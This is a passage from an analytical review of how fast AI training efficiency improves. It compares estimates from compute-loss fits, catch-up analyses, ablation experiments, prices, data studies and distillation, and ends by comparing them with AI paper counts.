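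Most of these models date from 2023 or later, so the higher figures could partly reflect a real speed-up since the period Ho and colleagues studied. The capability of the best models grew 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. However, the method used to identify this change detected an acceleration in 38% of tests on simulated data that had none, and more compute could also explain a faster rise in capability.

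### Catching up: 16× to 60× a year

The fastest headline estimate comes from Aaron Scher's December 2025 analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He took Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 and measured capability with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. At each of several index levels, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new low for training compute. The median slope was 16× a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted was 57×, which he rounds to 60×, a halving time of 2 months.

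The estimated rate varies enormously between score levels. The compute needed to reach a score of 50 fell about 2× a year, based on only two models, while the compute needed to reach 45 fell about 30,000× a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. The drop was so steep because xAI had used an unusual amount of compute, rather than because algorithms improved that much in a week.

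One critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Both were widely thought to owe their scores to huge amounts of compute rather than good methods, so any later model would look very efficient by comparison. The critic proposed calculating one rate for catching up with models like these and another for catching up with efficient leaders such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

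When Scher recalculated the rate without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the claim that those models were the main cause, but still thought the estimate was too high because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the test questions in training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also get some of their score from extra computing when they are used, which training compute does not include. Scher thinks this does not matter much because answering usually takes little computing.

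Mistakes in the compute figures are a more basic problem. The method uses the model with the lowest compute at each level, so a single figure that is far too low can determine the trend. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, mostly because of a couple of wrong entries in Epoch AI's database.

Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is 20× a year, not 60×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The critic agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up. Scher forecast that matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient Chinese model from September 2025, would take 20 times less compute a year later, and the critic forecast about 13 times less.

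### When methods and compute go together

In his essay, Ho describes a deeper objection to the statistical estimates, raised by the economist Parker Whitfill. The model from Ho and colleagues assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, but some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others at the same time. If the amount of compute a laboratory uses is related to the quality of its methods, the fit will attribute effects of one to the other.

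Suppose that ten times more compute raises a model's score by 10 points if the methods stay the same. Laboratory A trains with 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 50. Laboratory B uses ten times as much compute and methods that are ten times more efficient, so it scores 70. An analyst who assumes that both laboratories have the same methods concludes that ten times more compute adds 20 points. A year later, laboratory A again trains with 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 60. Its methods have become ten times more efficient, but the analyst expects a tenfold gain to add 20 points, so he calculates a gain of only about 3×.

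The error can also go in the other direction. If laboratory A uses 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 60, while laboratory B uses 10²⁴ FLOP with methods about three times as efficient and scores 55, then ten times more compute appears to add only 5 points. The analyst would then interpret a later 10-point improvement at the same compute as a 100-fold efficiency gain, when the true gain was about tenfold.

The bias could make the estimates too low or too high, depending on whether the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". At one-ninth of the rate, the compute needed would halve about every six years instead of every eight months.

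The Llama-based estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is less exposed to this problem because each family comes from one company using one recipe, and each model has its own value for the quality of its methods. However, the estimate is based on only twelve models.

Whitfill also estimated the rate with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Ho's essay lists their estimate as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×, while the growth rate Tadepalli takes from the same paper works out to about 3.6×. The estimate is also statistical and mostly reflects pre-training. Its interval is wide enough to include nearly every other estimate, so its agreement with the 2024 figure is weak support.

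Some newer evidence suggests much slower progress on some tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that models could typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. Limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well on four of six benchmarks, but the limit in mathematics kept rising.

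If methods had improved 10× a year on every task, later models should have exceeded all the old limits. But a limit near a benchmark's maximum score can't rise much even if methods improve, so stable limits don't prove that efficiency stayed the same. The contrast with mathematics at least suggests that no single rate applies to every ability.

### What prices reveal

Companies publish prices even when they keep compute secret, so some researchers measure how fast the price of a given level of performance falls. These prices reflect inference rather than training. Tadepalli cites a study by Cottier and colleagues that found raw prices falling 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

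Much of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips, lower profit margins, and developers using more compute to train small models to match larger ones, rather than from better methods. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut inference compute by about a factor of ten. Moving computation from use to training in this way could lower prices even if training efficiency had not improved at all.

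In a 2025 study separate from their retraining of LSTMs and Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove some of these effects. They looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same model, so competition should keep its price closer to its cost. The researchers then divided out hardware improvement of about 1.3× a year. For a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the remaining gain was 3.2× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

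This is close to the 2.7× a year that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training, although the two studies used different kinds of data. Tadepalli takes the match as a sign that training and inference have improved at similar rates. The match is encouraging but limited evidence, because the price estimate is based on a few open models over a short period and changes a lot with the score chosen.

### Gains after pre-training

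Before reasoning models, most of a model's training compute went into pre-training, so the rate of improvement in pre-training efficiency was a fair summary of progress, but it is no longer reliable. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that the training behind early reasoning models improved results on GPQA and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by about as much as using ten times more training compute.

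This was a one-time gain, not a yearly rate. If pre-training also improved 3× in the same year, the combined gain on those benchmarks would be about 30×, provided the two gains multiply. The gain could be much smaller on tasks that need no reasoning. The figure also leaves out the much greater computation a reasoning model uses for each answer.

Earlier post-training techniques also produced large gains, usually between 5× and 30× each according to a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues. These figures are rough, and because some techniques may overlap, multiplying the gains together would probably overstate the total.

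Estimating how fast post-training efficiency improves each year requires figures for the compute spent on post-training, which companies rarely publish. Ho knows of one estimate, 3× a year, in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. Anthropic calls the estimate informal and gives no reasoning for it. Studies of recent models include some post-training gains, since these raise the models' scores, but usually count only pre-training compute. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training in most of the models he studied. Leaving out post-training compute would cause a large error for Grok 4, which used a great deal of it.

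### Choosing a rate

The estimates are easier to compare side by side.

| Source | Evidence | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3×, later 1.5×–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model, mostly pre-training | 3×–3.6× | 2×–40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmarks, mostly since 2023 | 6× | 1×–50× |
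| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16×–60× | 2×–200× around Scher's own 20× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices of open models, hardware removed | 3.2× | 1.5×–6.8× |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four studies | 2.5× | 1.5×–7.5× |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | Personal judgement, all training | 10× | 2×–50× |

Tadepalli's figure of 2.5×, from October 2026, is the newest and lowest in the table. He wanted a rate for inference, so he gave half the weight in his average to the price study. He split the other half equally among Ho and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image recognition, and the part of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' retraining experiments that does not depend on scale. That part of the gain is only about 1.1× a year. The average leaves out all the faster estimates for recent models, so it is not evidence that progress has slowed.

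Ho's February 2026 estimate of a 10× efficiency gain per year covers both pre-training and post-training. He cautions that his guess might change from day to day and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Extrapolating from a few models can give absurd results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Projected over a year, that fivefold monthly gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

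Ho argues that progress is fast because several methods all give rates of several times a year, and because individual comparisons that don't need a statistical model also support this. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Given how scores rose with compute in other GPT models, this implies that efficiency improved 2× to 5× a year. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the studies rely on the same database of compute estimates. Developers who tune their models to benchmarks could also inflate all of these figures, an effect Ho thinks is real but modest.

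Suppose a developer trains a model today with 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 9,000 high-end graphics cards running for a year. If training efficiency improves 3× a year, a follower could match the model in two years with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1,000 cards for a year. At 10× a year, the follower would need 10²³ FLOP, or about 90 cards. Ho's interval is much wider, from 2× a year, at which the follower would still need about 2,300 cards, to 50× a year, at which it would need fewer than four.

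If the original developer instead used 10²⁵ FLOP again after two years, its effective compute would be 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with efficiency improving 3× a year, or 10²⁷ FLOP at 10× a year. This assumes that methods improve as quickly at the frontier as for followers, and by the same factor at every scale.

The number of cards needed to train a model matters to governments that want to regulate AI by monitoring large training runs. *The Closing Window* argues that they would have to keep lowering the compute threshold for oversight, and that this oversight would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. If training efficiency improved 3× a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than eight years to shrink to what one of today's high-end cards can do in a year. At 10× a year, it would take about four years.

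## What do efficiency measures miss or misattribute?

A rate of 10× a year is harder to believe when applied to particular models. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times more efficient. Ho doubts this in his essay for Epoch AI because the two designs are not very different. He suggests that much of the gain came from better training data and from a few methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Most efficiency studies cannot distinguish either of these from a steady supply of new algorithms.

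### Undoing the improvements one at a time

Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000× for better methods comes from a fitted trend, so it does not show which methods produced the gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual improvements by training a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern feature at a time with an older alternative, and measuring how much more compute each version needed to reach the same loss. They used a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

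| Modern feature | Older alternative | Gain measured alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, which marks word order by rotating the numbers that represent each word | Adding a fixed wave pattern | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a gated activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
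| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying such gains overstates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four features at once, the modern Transformer was only 1.33× more efficient than the resulting "Retro" version, although the separate gains implied 3.55×. From the LSTM to the modern Transformer, they measured a gain of 7.9×, where multiplication gave 21.7×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

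The joint figures are also rough. They come from lines fitted across many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7× for the Retro Transformer and 5.9× for the LSTM.

Three further improvements were hard to test on such small models, so the researchers took estimates from the literature. Mixture of experts, which uses only a few parts of the network for each token, might double efficiency. Better training text might give up to 3×, and better ways of dividing text into tokens about 1.6×. Including these brings the total to only about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

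### A lead that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing factor comes from scale. A small experiment correctly estimates a method's gain, f(C), for a large model if the gain is the same at every amount of compute C, but underestimates it if the gain rises with C.

To see which was true, they trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They fitted the best results at each level of compute with the formula

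L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where L is the loss and A is a constant. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

That small difference compounds. To cut the removable loss by a tenth, a Transformer needs about 3.1 times more compute and an LSTM about 4.8 times more, so the LSTM falls further behind with each cut. This is why the Transformer's lead grew from 7.9× at the easy threshold to 29× at the hard one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the lead at about 77× at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so the features added since 2017 seem to give a roughly constant gain.

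They identify one other scale-dependent gain, which comes from how developers divide a compute budget between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the network. A developer following this advice with ten times more compute would use 5.4 times more parameters but only 1.9 times more text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the earlier advice partly to experiments on models that were too small.

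Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the 2020 advice would have wasted. By their formula, correcting it saves almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but cuts compute by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18 at 10²⁴. The calculation assumes that developers had followed the 2020 advice, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

They then extended all the gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each gain's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

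| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total (log terms) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer that follows the 2020 advice | 352× | 72% |
| Switch to Chinchilla's split between network and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including 2× for mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. That gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their own exponents could explain the difference. The two changes explain a little over 70% of the full 22,000×.

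At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same reconstruction gives a total gain of only about 20× since 2012, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in ten years. If this is right, a university group training small models has gained far less from the past decade's algorithms than a company training large ones.

### The same models, two rates of progress

When an efficiency gain depends on scale, the yearly rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used for comparison. Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts Transformer and then changes only the training compute, which grows about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, making it 11.5 times as large after five years.

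Compared with ordinary dense Transformers, in which the whole network works on every token, the same models show a gain of 2× in the first year and still 2× in the fifth, so the growth rate is zero. Both rates are correct, but nobody invented anything in those five years. The rate against LSTMs is high only because an LSTM would need disproportionately more compute to match each larger model. A developer who already uses Transformers gets no benefit from that growth.

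Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this effect explains most of the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues found. He says the field switched to Transformers once, but Ho and colleagues' method kept counting that switch as new progress as the models grew.

One reader objected that the dataset includes many models of different sizes from after 2018, so if later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should have shown no progress. That is right in principle, but the reader conceded that compute and dates rise together in these data, which makes their effects hard to separate. Byrnes replied that he thought the result was easy to misread and was not accusing Ho and colleagues of a mistake. Ho now accepts that scale dependence probably accounts for part of the measured gains, and that his earlier work did not allow for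 it.

In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organisation Forethought treats the finding as only weak evidence that past rates of progress are a bad guide to future ones. It considers the finding somewhat stronger evidence that a policy to slow algorithmic progress would fail if compute kept growing, because larger runs would keep getting more out of existing methods.

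### How far to trust the extrapolation

Ho's main objection is that the experiments were tiny. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond that. Whether a gain depends on scale could change in larger runs, and nobody has trained LSTMs large enough to check.

Ho's essay discusses the first version of the paper, which gave a total of more than 20,000× at about 10²³ FLOP. The current version gives 3,360× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The smaller endpoint probably accounts for much of the difference, but a reader who compares only the totals would think most of the effect had disappeared.

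The total is very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% larger or smaller, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the exponents without fixing any measured point, it ranged from 17× to 2.2 million×. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in all of these cases, so there is better evidence that they dominate than there is for the size of the total. Both findings still depend on the fitted lines continuing unchanged.

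A weak baseline is another risk. If the researchers had tuned the Transformer well and the LSTM badly, the LSTM's line would be too shallow, exaggerating the Transformer's lead at every larger size. To reduce this risk, they searched for the best learning rate separately for each design at each of 11 sizes. They also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse, and one with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5.

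The paper concedes that better LSTM settings may exist. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers but have hardly studied how to scale up LSTMs. The paper gives the example of SGD, which researchers long considered much worse than Adam, AdamW's predecessor, for training Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap.

Some outside evidence supports the result. A 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol also found that Transformers gained more from scale than LSTMs. Another group's range of exponents for Transformers, 0.092 to 0.106, includes the value that Gundlach and colleagues found. The Chinchilla team's exponent was much higher, at 0.154, but that team used different text and a different tokenizer. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens. A Transformer's ability to use long passages hardly matters at that length, so their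 experiments may understate its lead over LSTMs in practical models.

Gundlach later compared the experiments with the NanoGPT speedrun for the years both cover, 2019 to 2023. The experiments imply a gain of 2.85×, and the speedrun 6.77×. He suspects that the experiments left out some useful innovations, and that some speedrun tricks work only on models of the size used in the speedrun.

### Small models in a second laboratory

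In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already proposed dividing improvements into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly at large scales. They put the Transformer in the second group. They estimated its gain over older translation systems at 20× to 50×, using those systems' compute figures.

They then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, adding one technique at a time. The gain is the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the altered model needed. A gain below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

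| Technique | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Multi-query and sparse attention use fewer computing resources to work out how much each word bears on the others. Sanderson and colleagues predicted they would help mainly at large scales. Both hurt the smaller model's performance and barely affected the larger one's, which fits the prediction, but neither had yet produced a gain. The techniques that were expected to help equally at both sizes helped less in the larger model. If that trend continued, small experiments would overstate their gains in large models, the opposite of the error Gundlach and colleagues describe.

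The evidence is limited because the experiments covered only two model sizes, one about twice the other, and the runs stopped at about a twelfth of the steps that full training would take. Some of the published numbers also conflict. With 110 million parameters, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the plain model (3.42 against 3.54), so its gain should be at least 1 by the method Sanderson and colleagues describe.

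Multiplying the separate gains approximates the joint gain much better here than it did for Gundlach and colleagues. For the smaller model, the gains from layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention multiply to 3.65×, close to the 3.48× measured for all three together. The two studies tested different combinations of features, so how much the gains overlap probably depends on the combination.

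### Better data counted as better algorithms

Beren Millidge, who has worked on training language models, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that analysts credit algorithms for progress that comes from data. He points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design and training method as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which is larger and includes a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages.

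Companies also spend heavily on data. Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data that people have written or labelled, at around $1 billion each, most of it from AI laboratories as far as he could tell. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and proposes training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more.

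A year later, Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of text. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At that scale, switching from 2019 to 2025 data cut the compute needed for the same score by 12×, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe cut it by 3.7×.

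This is the best direct support for Millidge's claim, but the gains from better data and better recipes overlap, much like those from the features that Gundlach and colleagues tested. The product of the two gains is 44×. When Patel and Han changed the recipe and the data together, the gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, which is smaller by a factor of about three. Patel and Han describe the two as mostly independent because their effects on the benchmark score nearly add up, but their effects on compute do not multiply.

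The result also depends on which dataset and recipe represent each year, and on how limited the tuning was. The Pile, a collection that includes research papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than an older collection of web pages. Patel and Han think this is because their benchmarks reward ordinary English web text. The Pile might do much better on a coding test.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Li and colleagues in which most older web collections were within 3× of one another, although Li and colleagues claimed a gain of 10× for their own. In his follow-up, Gundlach looked at how much text it took to match GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 with under 30 billion tokens, while OpenAI had used about 100 billion. But part of that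 saving comes from avoiding repetition, because OpenAI had run through a small collection many times. Gundlach guesses that cleaner text alone, with its quantity held fixed, gave a gain of 2× to 4×.

Data quality may also matter less in larger models. Patel and Han suggest that a small network can learn only some of what is in its training data, while a large one has room for nearly everything. A developer who heavily filtered a fixed stock of text would also have to repeat what remained many times, which works less well than using more text of lower average quality. Nobody has repeated the experiment at the scale of commercial models, so the 12× is a poor guide to what companies gain.

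Better training data distorts some estimates more than others, depending on how the analyst measured performance. Ho and colleagues used loss on fixed collections of text, and Byrnes argues that better data reduces that loss only slightly. If so, data can explain little of the 2.7× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. It could explain much more of the higher rates from studies that use benchmark scores, including MIRI's 16× to 60×, because developers choose and create training data to raise those scores.

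### Training aimed at the test

Some of the gain from better data may not carry over to other tasks. Millidge compares older models to a child who has wandered in from the jungle and newer ones to a child prepared since birth for one exam, who does better on it without being more able. He writes that Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than Qwen3 does, but no benchmark tests this knowledge.

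Companies now also build copies of popular websites and computer systems for models to practise tasks in, and pay doctors and other specialists to write worked answers. Millidge doesn't dismiss the resulting gains as cheating, because he thinks this knowledge is worth having. But an efficiency gain is the reduction in compute needed to reach a fixed score. If the training material increasingly resembles the test, the same score would indicate less general ability each year, and the measured gain would partly reflect that decline.

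Comparing old and new models on tasks that nobody trained for would solve this problem, but it is difficult because people write benchmarks for abilities they care about, and developers train for those abilities too.

### Distillation and uncounted compute

Distillation can make measured savings very large because analysts usually count only the small model's training compute. In his essay, Ho notes that synthetic data has the same effect when a larger model generates it.

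Suppose a company trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then trains a small model on the large one's answers with 10²³ FLOP, and the two reach about the same benchmark score. An analyst who compares only the compute used to train each model finds an efficiency gain of 100×. If the analyst adds the large model's compute to the small one's, the small model took slightly more compute than the large one, and the gain disappears. If the company made ten small models this way and the analyst divided the large model's compute evenly among them, each would account for 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a gain of about 9×.

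The 100× figure is a fair measure of how cheaply followers can catch up, since they can buy answers from a finished model without paying to train it. But it is a poor guide to progress at the frontier, where developers have no larger model to copy.

Distillation doesn't account for all of the measured progress. Ho points out that some studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. But developers don't always disclose distillation, so analysts may have missed some cases. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

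Byrnes thinks that distillation also explains most of the yearly gain of about 3× that Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the prices of open models. A reader replied that distillation should raise efficiency only once, when it is introduced. Byrnes answered that the large models keep improving, so a small model of fixed size that learns from this year's best should beat one that learned from last year's. Both may be right, because the method could stay the same while the models that developers copy improve. How much of the gain came from distillation can't be determined from the price data alone.

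### What "algorithmic progress" contains

Byrnes sorts the changes that people call algorithmic progress into five kinds. He says he has never trained a language model, and his numbers are guesses that draw heavily on Gundlach and colleagues.

- **The core learning method.** This includes the network's design and the optimizer. After the Transformer itself, Byrnes thinks that improvements since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year.
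- **Long passages.** Techniques that reduce memory use let models work with much longer text. He considers them important but has no estimate of their size.
- **Engineering for particular hardware.** Such work can speed up a poor first version by perhaps 20×, but it has a ceiling because no chip can run above full capacity.
- **Data.** This covers expert-written examples, filtering and distillation.
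- **New kinds of training and use.** Examples are learning from human ratings, long reasoning before an answer, and the use of images or tools.

One reader disputed the boundary around the last kind. A small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that doesn't, so an analyst can express reasoning as a saving in compute, as Ho and Berg did. Another reader listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, including a version of Muon. A member of Gundlach's team replied that their paper covers only the years up to mid-2023. Its finding that a few large changes dominate therefore may not have held since then.

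Byrnes checked his guesses against nanochat, a newer training package from Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He splits the 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the core method, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the exercise shows that his account is possible but not that it is correct. It still illustrates how little of a large fall in cost may come from better learning methods.

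### Abilities reached for the first time

Efficiency studies measure progress only after some system has reached the chosen score. Hernandez and Brown give AlexNet a gain of 1× because it was the first network to reach its level of accuracy. But AlexNet was a major advance, and earlier methods might have needed enormous compute to match it.

DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari video games in 2013. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling it up to match AlphaGo, the company's later Go program, could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used. Further back, some tasks could only have been done by trying every possibility, which would have taken astronomically more compute. They conclude that efficiency may often improve faster before an ability first appears than afterwards. They think first-time abilities could represent gains of 100× or more, so they consider their own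 44× figure too low.

The argument is persuasive about the direction of the error but not its size, because nobody ran the scaled-up DQN and the 1,000× is an illustration. An analyst could also make the gain almost as large as they liked by choosing a worse starting method, the same reference problem that Gundlach and colleagues found with LSTMs. Hernandez and Brown recommend studying the whole curve of performance against compute in these cases, since a single factor may not mean much.

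The 352× figure for the LSTM is an attempt to quantify this kind of progress. It is entirely an extrapolation, because no LSTM ever matched the large Transformers of 2023.

### Stability and speed

Some improvements matter because they keep a training run from failing. As networks grow, the adjustments to their parameters can suddenly become huge or shrink to nothing, and the run may have to start again. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD in batches of more than 128 examples, although SGD's measured disadvantage in small runs was only 1.67×. Patel and Han had similar trouble when they used the GPT-3 recipe to train on the Pile. They argue that research on model design since 2019 was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, and that their 3.7× estimate doesn't include this benefit.

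Efficiency measures compare two completed training runs. They miss the benefit of a technique that lets a developer complete a run ten times larger than before, unless someone also counts the failed attempts that the technique prevents, and developers rarely publish those.

Other improvements make training faster without reducing the number of operations. Chips can often calculate faster than they can fetch data from memory. FlashAttention, introduced in 2022, rearranges the work so that less data moves. Under Sanderson and colleagues' definition, its gain is 1× because the model does the same arithmetic, but in their own runs it cut training from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 for the larger one. Hernandez and Brown also left out savings from less precise arithmetic and from keeping chips busier.

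Gundlach tried to estimate the size of these effects from the cost of training the largest GPT-2, which fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to $672 in Karpathy's 2024 version. He attributes about 10× of the drop to cheaper hardware and 3× to fewer operations, which leaves a little over 2× for everything else. His inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the remainder might be close to nothing or fairly large.

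The share of a chip's top speed that developers achieve in training has not risen steadily. A reader of Byrnes's essay collected figures of 30% for a single-chip run in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, which used 32,000 chips. Connecting more chips creates delays, so engineers must keep improving the software just to maintain that share.

Treating work that restores chip utilization as algorithmic progress can lead to counting it twice. Byrnes gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because of the added delays. Its engineers get it back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5× improvement in its algorithms, but a forecaster who multiplied that by the growth in chips would overstate effective compute by half.

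## Do paper counts and efficiency measures agree?

Paper counts and efficiency measures both show AI research advancing, but at very different speeds. No published study seems to have directly compared the two for AI as a whole. The closest work is by economists who compare research effort with results to see whether new ideas are getting harder to find. They often measure effort by counting papers or authors, so their results give some idea of how well such counts measure it.

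### Papers and efficiency on one scale

A doubling means the same thing for papers as for efficiency, so the number of doublings per year puts both on one scale.

| Measure | Period | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers in OpenAlex (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2024 | 0.12 |
| arXiv papers in cs.AI (Contaldi) | 2022–2025 | 0.56 |
| Efficiency in image recognition (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 0.75 |
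| Efficiency of language models, at about 3× a year (Ho and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 1.6 |

The yearly number of AI papers grew about 2.5-fold between 2013 and 2024, which is 1.3 doublings. The trend that Ho and colleagues found implies language models became about 22,000 times more efficient over nine years, or 14 doublings. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives a lower figure, 3,360-fold, but that is still nearly 12 doublings.

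Douglas and Verstyuk compared papers with results over a longer period. They built an index from 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, which rises when a system beats an old record or when researchers introduce a new test. The index doubled every two and a half to three years, while the number of AI papers doubled every ten years. They also built a model that predicts both measures from the number of computer scientists and the stock of computing power. In the last decade, papers mostly fell short of the model's predictions and benchmark results mostly exceeded them, while in earlier decades roughly the opposite happened. Paper counts and benchmark results have therefore diverged, though the index reflects more compute as well as better methods.

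Both measures can be accurate even though they grow at different rates. Papers reflect the work that goes into research, and a steady amount of work can produce gains that compound. If a team stays at ten engineers and cuts the cost of a process by 10% every year, the cost falls by 88% in twenty years.

Computer chips are a real example. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* estimates that chip density grew about 35% a year, or roughly half a million-fold from 1971 to 2015, while the number of researchers rose nearly 20-fold. People don't treat this gap as evidence that the researchers were miscounted.

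### Do the gains come when the papers do?

Comparing when paper counts and efficiency rise is a better test of agreement than comparing how much they rise. If paper counts tracked progress in methods, unusually large efficiency gains should coincide with, or soon follow, unusually large numbers of papers.

The number of AI papers has grown fairly smoothly, but the big ideas have arrived unevenly. In Gundlach and colleagues' decomposition, the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gain in log terms, yet the paper total for 2017, when the Transformer appeared, doesn't stand out from other years.

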